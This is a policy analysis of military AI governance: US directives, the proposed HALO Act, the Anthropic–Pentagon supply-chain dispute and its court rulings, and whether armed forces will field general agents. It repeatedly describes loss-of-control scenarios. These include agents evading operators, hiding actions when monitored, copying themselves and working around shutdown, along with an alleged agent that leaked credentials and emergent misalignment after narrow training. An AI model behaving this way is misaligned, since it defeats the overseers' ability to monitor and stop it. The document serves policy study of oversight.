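The Defense Department's inspector general can audit its AI programs, including classified ones. The DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2025) governance and acquisition process, for example, produced two recommendations, one of which the office had already carried out when the evaluation appeared. Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order a program to stop. By law, the secretary of defense can block an audit or investigation that would expose sensitive operational or intelligence matters, but Congress must then be told. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

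Congress has stronger powers because it can cut off a program's funding. Intelligence agencies must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. An AI agent that escaped its operators' control on a classified network could well count as one. This may be the clearest duty to report such an event to anyone outside the executive branch. But the agency first decides which failures are significant, and the committees cannot ask about an incident they never hear of.

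In a letter dated 21 September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies were putting acceleration and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times. Reed and Warner are the senior Democrats on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, respectively.

### The HALO Act and the annual defense bill

Senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill in June 2026 that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, would require the same two senior reviews and a new review when a weapon's algorithms or mission change materially. It would bar a drone that lost contact with its operators from choosing new targets. The bill also fixes the ethical principles and the 2022 plan as they stood on 1 January 2025, so Hegseth could not satisfy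 it with his later definition of "Responsible AI". It omits the directive's waiver for urgent military need, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statute.

Several of the bill's provisions resemble civilian AI safety law. The department's director of operational testing would keep a central record of failures and unintended behavior, and tests would have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Military staff could report AI dangers confidentially. The department would have to stop using any weapon it could not certify as compliant. Much of this work would fall to a testing office that Hegseth had ordered cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

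The bill's most relevant rule for loss of control bars a weapon from expanding its limits on actions, targets, area and time without explicit human authorization. But the bill copies the directive's exceptions, and its testing rules also cover only weapons. The main requirements would therefore not cover an autonomous hacking tool or an office agent that gave itself new permissions.

Parts of the HALO Act would still apply to them. Its whistleblower protections cover all AI used for military or intelligence purposes, and the department would have to report to Congress twice a year on significant operational uses of any AI, including failure modes. It is less clear whether the bill's bans on uses such as tracking people for their political views would apply. One section applies these bans to all the department's activities, including intelligence analysis, but a later one exempts autonomous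 systems that are not weapons.

An amendment to the annual defense authorization act usually becomes law more easily than a stand-alone bill. The fiscal 2027 act is the first since NSPM-11, so it is an obvious place for such rules. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee inside the department to study systems more advanced than any now in use, including artificial general intelligence, and to plan how to govern them. These provisions leave the department to set its own limits.

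### The law of war and the UN talks

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom and China are parties. The United States is not, but its Department of Defense conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no international body checks the result.

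A legal review could stop some uncontrollable weapons. The law of war forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so a drone that chose victims unpredictably should fail the review. Legal reviews are less suited to other AI systems. Lawyers might not regard an agent that manages supplies as a weapon. They may also learn little about a model's next version from reviewing the current one, and under Hegseth's strategy the next version could arrive within weeks.

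States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons now has a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Drafts have covered weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, and have called for human judgment and control suited to the context. Because the group works by consensus, one major military power can block a treaty. The General Assembly needs only a majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks in New York, with Russia among those opposed. However, General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and both sets of talks concern weapons, not AI agents on military networks.

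A US-led political declaration from 2023 calls on states to be able to detect unintended behavior in military AI and to disengage or deactivate any system that shows it. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding, and China has not joined.

### Britain and China

The UK Ministry of Defence's internal rule, Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024, is broader than the American weapons directive because it covers AI across defence, including software that is not part of a weapon. The main parts of the ministry must each name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones to a higher level. An autonomous planning agent would need a risk assessment in Britain even though the US weapons directive would not cover it. The ministry still enforces the rule itself. An independent commissioner,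 who is a senior judge, inspects the intelligence services' use of surveillance powers, but these inspections address intrusion into people's lives, not whether the services can control their software.

China has published diplomatic positions but no detailed military directive comparable to the American or British ones. Its UN papers since 2018 define the autonomous weapons it would prohibit by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Two of these, the lack of an off switch and unexpected learning, describe loss of control more directly than anything in Directive 3000.09. But the definition seems to require all five at once, and hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. China and the United States also agreed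 in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The People's Liberation Army may have internal rules that apply more widely, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

### Whether any of these rules addresses loss of control

Several military and intelligence agencies have rules for their own AI, but the rules with precise requirements are mostly about weapons, and those that cover AI in general are vague. This matters for an AI agent that runs on a military network, holds passwords and writes code, because it could evade its operators without using a weapon.

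| Rule | Does it cover such an agent? | What it requires about control | Who can set it aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | A weapon must stop or seek instructions if it cannot keep to its limits | The deputy secretary, for the senior review |
| 2020 ethical principles | Yes | Operators must be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves | Department leaders, since the principles are policy |
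| NSPM-11 | Yes, once an agency fields it | Systems must be steerable and controllable | The president |
| HALO Act (proposed) | Only its reporting and whistleblower rules | A weapon may not expand its own limits | Congress |

None of the American military rules with a detailed public text contains an equivalent of California's rule on models that get around oversight during internal use. A program could satisfy the "governable" principle by giving operators an off switch, which works only if they notice the problem in time. It could do so without anyone testing whether the model would hide its actions, copy itself elsewhere or behave better when it detected a test.

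Officials may be addressing this in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc". These measures could be stricter than any published rule. But program managers can follow a secret rule only if someone with the right clearance tells them about it, and GAO found that officials did not always follow even the public rules.

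## Suppliers' terms as a limit on military use

A private contract can put conditions on a military program that no civilian regulator has authority over. If a company sells its model only on certain terms, an agency that wants the model has to accept them, even if every AI statute exempts the agency. Such terms work only if the agency needs that particular supplier and the supplier can tell whether the agency is complying with them.

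### What a supplier can control

A usage policy lists things the customer agrees not to do with a model. Since March 2025, Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon, through partner companies, with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its commercial ones and permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court described the policy as "purely contractual" because Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. If an analyst broke the policy on an air-gapped network, Anthropic would find out only if someone inside told the company.

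Refusals that a company trains into a model last longer because they stay with the model on any network. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission, so a company can loosen even trained refusals when a customer complains. The Pentagon's plan to train commercial models further on classified data could also weaken trained refusals, intentionally or not.

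Suppliers can also monitor what customers do. On its commercial service, Anthropic runs software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The software on Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software cannot interrupt the model.

A supplier's last resort is to withdraw. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer quickly, but Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model it has delivered to the Pentagon. It can only stop providing new versions and support, and the government might not allow even that. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

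### How the dispute with Anthropic developed

In the fall of 2025, the Department of Defense was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans had always been part of its military terms, including when the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services.

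Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the department that the company had no objection to that use. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

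The department could not stop using Claude immediately. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, within hours of Trump's order, US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets in strikes on Iran. Trump and Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition.

Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other companies' models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven targeting software had switched months earlier. Michael expected to finish the move by the end of September.

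### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for criticizing them in public. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

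The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). In April it refused to suspend the designation during what it called "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent.

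Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates a model's function when it deliberately trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA to require malice.

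Both rulings remain in effect, so Lin's permanent injunction blocks one designation, but the FASCSA designation still keeps Claude out of the department's contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

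Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. A victory would make Anthropic eligible for defense work again but would not require the department to buy Claude.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

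The government mainly argues on democratic grounds that a supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful military use, because nobody elected it to have a say in military policy. Voters choose the president, and Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, while a company's executives answer to its owners. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. On that view, Anthropic's restrictions would do little except give the company the power to interpret them.

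A practical argument against such terms is that an officer defending a base against a drone swarm might not have time to call the supplier for an exception. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. The D.C. Circuit considered it reasonable to fear that a model would refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people would die as a result, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

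Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Amodei told Michael that the limits reflected "how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. The company repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the terms unacceptable.

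Seventeen former national-security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

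The government's arguments are good reasons not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to make that choice. The arguments also support keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the department, where a refusal could do the same damage. They do not justify Hegseth's original order, which barred military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The weakness in Anthropic's position is that its terms protected the public only as long as the department could not find an equally capable supplier with fewer objections.

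### What other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI signed a contract for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a statement of principles on 8 July, in which it said that its defense contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions". OpenAI also said that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the highest-risk uses.

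OpenAI's stated limits are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic lost its contracts over. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the deal's wording still allows any use the government considers legal. If so, the department could decide for itself what counts as directing an autonomous weapon, and OpenAI's bans would add little to existing law.

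The eight companies in the May 2026 agreements were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's announcement described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other seven accepted the same terms as OpenAI, but this is a guess. Reflection, which DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, would have less leverage than the others, because a company can't threaten to withhold a model it has already released to everyone.

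The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing the Pentagon. They show that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic went well beyond selling software. The companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and to run "risk forecasting" exercises about future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

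OpenAI's February contract also lets the company place engineers in combatant commands to help military staff use its system. The government completely redacted the contract's "System Oversight" section. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may contain one.

One released document, a version of OpenAI's contract from early February, called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said the document was a draft and that it had rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said it was not the final version. The department has not released the version it considers correct. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for a more compliant model, but not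 that OpenAI agreed to provide one.

### Limits on use and safeguards against loss of control

Most of this dispute concerned what people may order an AI to do, not loss of control. The Pentagon could have kept all its promises to Anthropic and still lost control of Claude. A ban on mass surveillance does not stop an AI agent from evading its operators. A ban on autonomous weapons helps somewhat, since a misbehaving model can do less damage if it isn't connected to a weapon. But Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, in which an agent might have hacking tools and network access that would help it escape.

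A supplier can accept "any lawful use" without giving up safeguards against loss of control. The department can test a model, log its actions and keep a working off switch whatever the mission.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still discourage some of these safeguards. The majority considered how a supplier's choices affect a model's function and gave no weight to good motives. A company might, for example, train an agent to stop work whenever someone disables its activity logs. This would guard against loss of control, but it could also halt an operation, much as a refusal to select targets would. The department might welcome the feature, and nothing suggests that it has punished a company for one like it. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may extend to any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's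 operational needs, so a cautious company might leave the feature out.

### A dangerous flaw in a model on a secret network

A company might test its own copy of a model and discover that the model hides its actions when it detects monitoring, when the same model is already running on a classified military network.

The public parts of the contracts do not clearly require the company to warn the Pentagon about a known danger in its model. The briefings on model performance come closest to such a requirement, while the risk forecasting mainly concerns future models. The redacted sections may contain a stricter duty. State law might require the company to report the danger to state officials, but they have no power over the military's copy. The company would still have good reasons to warn the Pentagon, since by concealing the danger it could lose its customer and, if someone were hurt, its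 legal defense. If the company had supplied the model through a partner, it might not know which units were using the model and would have to rely on the partner or the Pentagon to pass on the warning.

Only the department, or a contractor running the system for it, could switch the model off, and the company could not repair it remotely. According to evidence the government did not dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. The department and its cloud providers then test the replacement before approving it, using prompts that imitate real work. The flawed model had presumably passed these tests, and a model that behaves well when it detects monitoring could pass them again.

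While the department waited for a replacement, it could shut the model down, restrict its access or keep using it. If OpenAI had supplied the model, its embedded engineers could help with that choice, but the published contract language describes them as helping staff use the system and does not mention any authority to stop it.

Replacing Claude took more than six months, even with an order from the president. But that was a planned migration. Administrators could disable a dangerous model much faster if commanders were willing to work without it. Michael has called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. With several suppliers, commanders could move urgent work to another company's model if that model did not have the same flaw.

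## Whether military programs would build general agentic systems

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over models that already write code, assess intelligence and help identify targets. But the argument about exempt programs holds only if a military has a general agentic system that can evade its operators and do enormous damage. Whether it gets one depends on which models it obtains and how much freedom it gives them.

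### What a catastrophic loss of control would require

An AI system would probably have to meet four conditions before a loss of control could be catastrophic. It would need broad competence to get past obstacles outside its assigned task, such as a locked account or a suspicious administrator. It would have to act for long periods without a person approving each step. It would need access to networks, money, computing power or weapons. Its goals would also have to differ from its operators' goals.

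An agent's goals can diverge from its developers' goals without anything like malice. Developers train agents by rewarding results, and an agent may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping a server running might treat an administrator's shutdown command as a fault to work around.

If one of the conditions is missing, the damage is usually limited. A chatbot with bad goals but no access to other computers can mislead its users, who can then stop using it. A drone swarm that attacks the wrong village causes a disaster, but its batteries run out and it cannot build more drones.

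The ratings below cover competence, autonomy and access, which a military program chooses for its systems. They leave out divergent goals because nobody chooses to give a system such goals and testers cannot yet reliably detect them. The ratings are rough and describe typical versions of each system.

| System | Broad competence | Acts for long without approval | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition model | No | No | Sensor images |
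| Drone swarm | No | For minutes or hours, in a set area | Weapons and a radio link |
| Chatbot for staff work | Yes | No | Documents that users supply |
| Agent that plans campaigns | Yes | Possibly for days | Military data, perhaps orders to units |
| Cyber agent | Yes, if it runs on a general model | For hours or longer | Networks, passwords and other computers |
| Agent that does AI research | Yes | For days | Computing power and the code of future models |

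The research agent could be the most dangerous of the six because it could influence how its successors are trained. Civilian laboratories use such agents, but public sources do not describe a military one. The important cases for exempt programs are planning and cyber agents.

### Why armed forces might want narrow systems

Commanders want equipment that behaves predictably. Testers can fire a missile at many targets and count the misses, but they cannot list every situation a general agent might face. A narrow system is also easier to certify because its requirements are easier to write down.

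The Army wants a system of defensive cyber agents that separates real threats from false alarms and keeps a complete record of its actions, according to DefenseScoop. An Army official also warned companies that agents with security flaws would give attackers another way in.

Armed forces hold commanders responsible for what happens under their command, which gives officers a personal reason to keep AI under close control. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in August 2026 that people bore all the risk and that no agent had been released to take on any of it, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*.

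Computing power is another limit. A drone's small processor cannot run a large model, and the drone cannot depend on one in a distant data center because it may lose its radio link. Data centers are also short of capacity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that this shortage scared him and that the department should choose models of the right size for each job (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

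The best evidence for a preference for narrow systems is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its planners want it to begin operating by October 2027, but creating a new combatant command requires legislation. They have noted that Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress does not act.

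The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that Hegseth named "superintelligence" among the developments that have made precise weapons cheap. But a drone can find a tank without being able to write software or deceive an administrator. If the new command mostly buys such drones, it will increase the risk of targeting errors and escalation much more than the risk of an AI takeover.

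These reasons for narrowness apply best to weapons. Drones carry simple software because their computing power is limited, but a planning agent in a data center would not have to be simple for that reason. A smaller language model can still attempt almost any task, though less well, so it isn't necessarily narrow. A commander can be responsible for a general agent just as he is for staff officers with many skills. The requirement to certify systems is a weaker barrier because Hegseth's strategy lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove.

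### The seven projects of the January 2026 strategy

In that strategy, the Department of War named seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader. The last column below is inferred from their short public descriptions.

| Project | Purpose | AI it would probably use |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Mostly narrow drone software |
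| Agent Network | AI agents help manage battles and support decisions | General models, narrow tools or both |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster simulations of combat | A mixture |
| Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons within hours | General models for analysis and design |
| Project Grant | Deterrence relies on "dynamic pressure" instead of fixed positions | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get commercial models | General chatbots |
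| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take over office work | General models with limited tools |

Agent Network comes closest to a general agentic system. It covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. A single agent that handled all of this would need to understand logistics, intelligence and enemy behavior, work for days, and have some control over weapons.

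The project may be only a collection of separate tools, such as one that suggests supply routes and another that matches targets to available aircraft. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* notes that the strategy does not require agents to use generative models, the class that includes chatbots, and that several techniques could work. "Decision support" suggests that people would make the decisions, although executing a kill chain goes beyond advice. The strategy does not specify which steps would need human approval.

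Besides the seven projects, the department's strategy speeds up special initiatives in classified annexes, and these could be narrower or more ambitious than anything in the table.

### General models in everyday use

Commercial models are general from the start, so a military that buys one for office work also gets a model that can write code and plan. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to such models. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before then. The site attracted more than 800,000 users within about a month, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, and passed one million in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*.

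The latest figures conflict. Harper reports that on 22 September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave a total of 1.7 million users, about half a million of whom used AI nearly every day. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that a day later Stanley said up to two million people were using the platform each week. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Stanley had already given the figure of 1.7 million by early July.

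Most of this use is far from dangerous autonomy. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal in August, and that ChatGPT Mil is meant for unclassified documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Staff had built more than 100,000 "agents" on GenAI.mil by July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*. However, one official with access to the platform told Vincent that he could not build agents on it. He said that work that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The count may therefore include many simple assistants, which are chatbots with saved instructions for routine tasks such as filling in a travel form. Some military-built agents do more. According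 to MeriTalk, one that Army Captain Ryan Hetrick's team made for officials working on the football World Cup cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programs. Vincent describes the versions already available to staff as tuned for military or government use but does not say what the tuning involved. It could be anything from new instructions to further training, and only further training would change the model itself.

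Commercial models have also reportedly supported combat operations. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* cites American media reports that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations thinks Claude probably did mundane work, such as analyzing satellite images for people to interpret. If he is right, the model had broad abilities and access to sensitive data but little autonomy.

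Agents can also gain access to military systems without any commander approving it. In October 2026 WIRED reported an allegation that an Accenture contractor had connected his personal Claude coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network. According to IBTimes UK, the agent had administrative access through the contractor's credentials for about two months and could write and deploy software. It also appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations to be without merit. If they are true, the agent may still have done only what its user and its software allowed, but the case would show that an official preference for narrow systems is not enough to keep general ones out.

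### Cyber operations

Autonomy is more useful in cyber operations than in office work, because attacks can move faster than people can respond. In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen people, to build AI agents. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the task force has designed a full cyber protection team of agents. It trained agents in an isolated test environment and then let them work on the Army's part of the Defense Department's network.

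The agents have narrow roles, such as analyzing data, and people check and retrain them before they move on to new tasks. Eubank said in October that none had strayed. This is only mildly reassuring, because he commands the program and an agent that successfully concealed its actions would also appear not to have strayed. The narrow roles match what defenders of military practice would expect, but Eubank added that the command plans to reduce the agents' restrictions step by step as they learn, which would move the program away from such roles.

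The Army has asked companies for offensive AI agents that can find targets on an enemy network by themselves and copy themselves to other machines, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), which summarizes documents obtained by The Intercept. A project page states that the agents "must operate with minimal human oversight". They would also report back to the Army as little as possible.

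Engineers who want to keep control of an agent would normally make it easy to observe and unable to copy itself, but an offensive agent needs the opposite properties, or the enemy would find it. If such an agent spread to the wrong network, the Army might not know and might be unable to recall it. Experts told The Intercept that agents could pass through civilian systems, such as those of a water utility, on the way to a target.

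The plans do not prove that the Army wants a general agentic system. Operators could set in advance what the agent attacks and where, and the Army wants the software to be lightweight, which favors a small model. Programs that copy themselves across networks have existed for decades without general intelligence. No working tool from this program is publicly known, and the Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about preventing unintended damage. The risk would be much greater if the Army built the tool on a frontier model, because the agent could find ways around obstacles its designers had not foreseen.

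US Cyber Command, which directs cyber operations for the whole military, wants frontier models. Its chief AI officer said the command intends to use the strongest ones, whatever their supplier or country of origin, and is building systems that can switch between them, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). He said operators might want an open-source Chinese model. In that case, American safety law would offer little protection, because state regulators would struggle to enforce it against a developer in China.

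### Buying, adapting and training a model

Most public evidence about how militaries get general models is about buying them rather than adapting or training them. Mazol described the models available in early 2025 as "homebrew", made by the Air Force Research Laboratory and other military organizations. Commercial frontier models have since replaced them, and Stanley calls the US Defense Department's procurement approach "commercial-first".

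Forecast International contrasts AI with GPS and drones, which owe much more to military research. For AI, the department looks for uses for what private companies invent. Adoption used to be slow. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud, whereas Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of public release. If the department meets that target, its models will be only weeks behind the commercial frontier and about as general and capable as everyone else's.

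Adapting a model can change its behavior in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples requested insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class.

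A military that trained a model to attack computers might therefore avoid the problem by presenting the work as authorized. But the experiment shows that narrow training can affect a model's general behavior, so a military would have to test the whole model again, not just its new skill.

No public source shows any state training its own frontier model for defense. Governments have paid for large civilian models, such as the Falcon series from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi. France's armed forces ministry has turned to a private French company, Mistral AI. A government might have trained a model in secret, though a larger training run would be harder to hide. But a military can buy a general model instead of training its own.

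### China and the pressure from rivals

American officials often cite China as the reason to move quickly on AI. Stanley said in September that slowing AI development would amount to "unilateral disarmament" (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The argument is strongest if China is giving its own forces general AI.

Some public information suggests that China has integrated AI into its military, although Verdi and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Euronews that none did, as Desmarais reports. In November 2024 Reuters described ChatBIT, a system that Chinese researchers had built by adapting Llama, a model that Meta had released publicly. Two of the institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers optimized ChatBIT for answering military questions, but trained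 it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a small amount for a language model.

In October 2025 Reuters reported that a dozen procurement notices from China's army that year had mentioned models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The state-owned manufacturer Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself. This evidence shows what the army wants to buy and what Norinco claims, but it doesn't establish what works in the field.

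This evidence suggests that China's military, like America's, is adapting and buying civilian models. It does not show a general agent that is free to act on military networks. Rivalry still creates real pressure, because officials in each country respond to what they fear the other is doing, and secrecy on both sides makes those fears hard to disprove.

### Proposals for a national AGI project

A state that wanted AI beyond what companies sell could start its own program. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The proposal included long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, so even this program would have relied on private developers.

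Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, but the evidence does not support a prediction that specific. The commission's proposal shows that the idea has official backing, but Congress does not appear to have funded such a project. The government can already get much of what it would want through contracts, and taking over the industry would disrupt the companies making the progress.

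A national project could also provoke other states. Fujimoto and Benz describe a proposed form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If governments expected such attacks, some would decide against a national project, but others might hide theirs, which could make it harder to oversee.

The closest existing program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. He compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research. The Department of Energy runs it and is building the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Researchers will use the platform to train scientific foundation models, large models that can support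 many tasks in fields such as materials or biology. They will also create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

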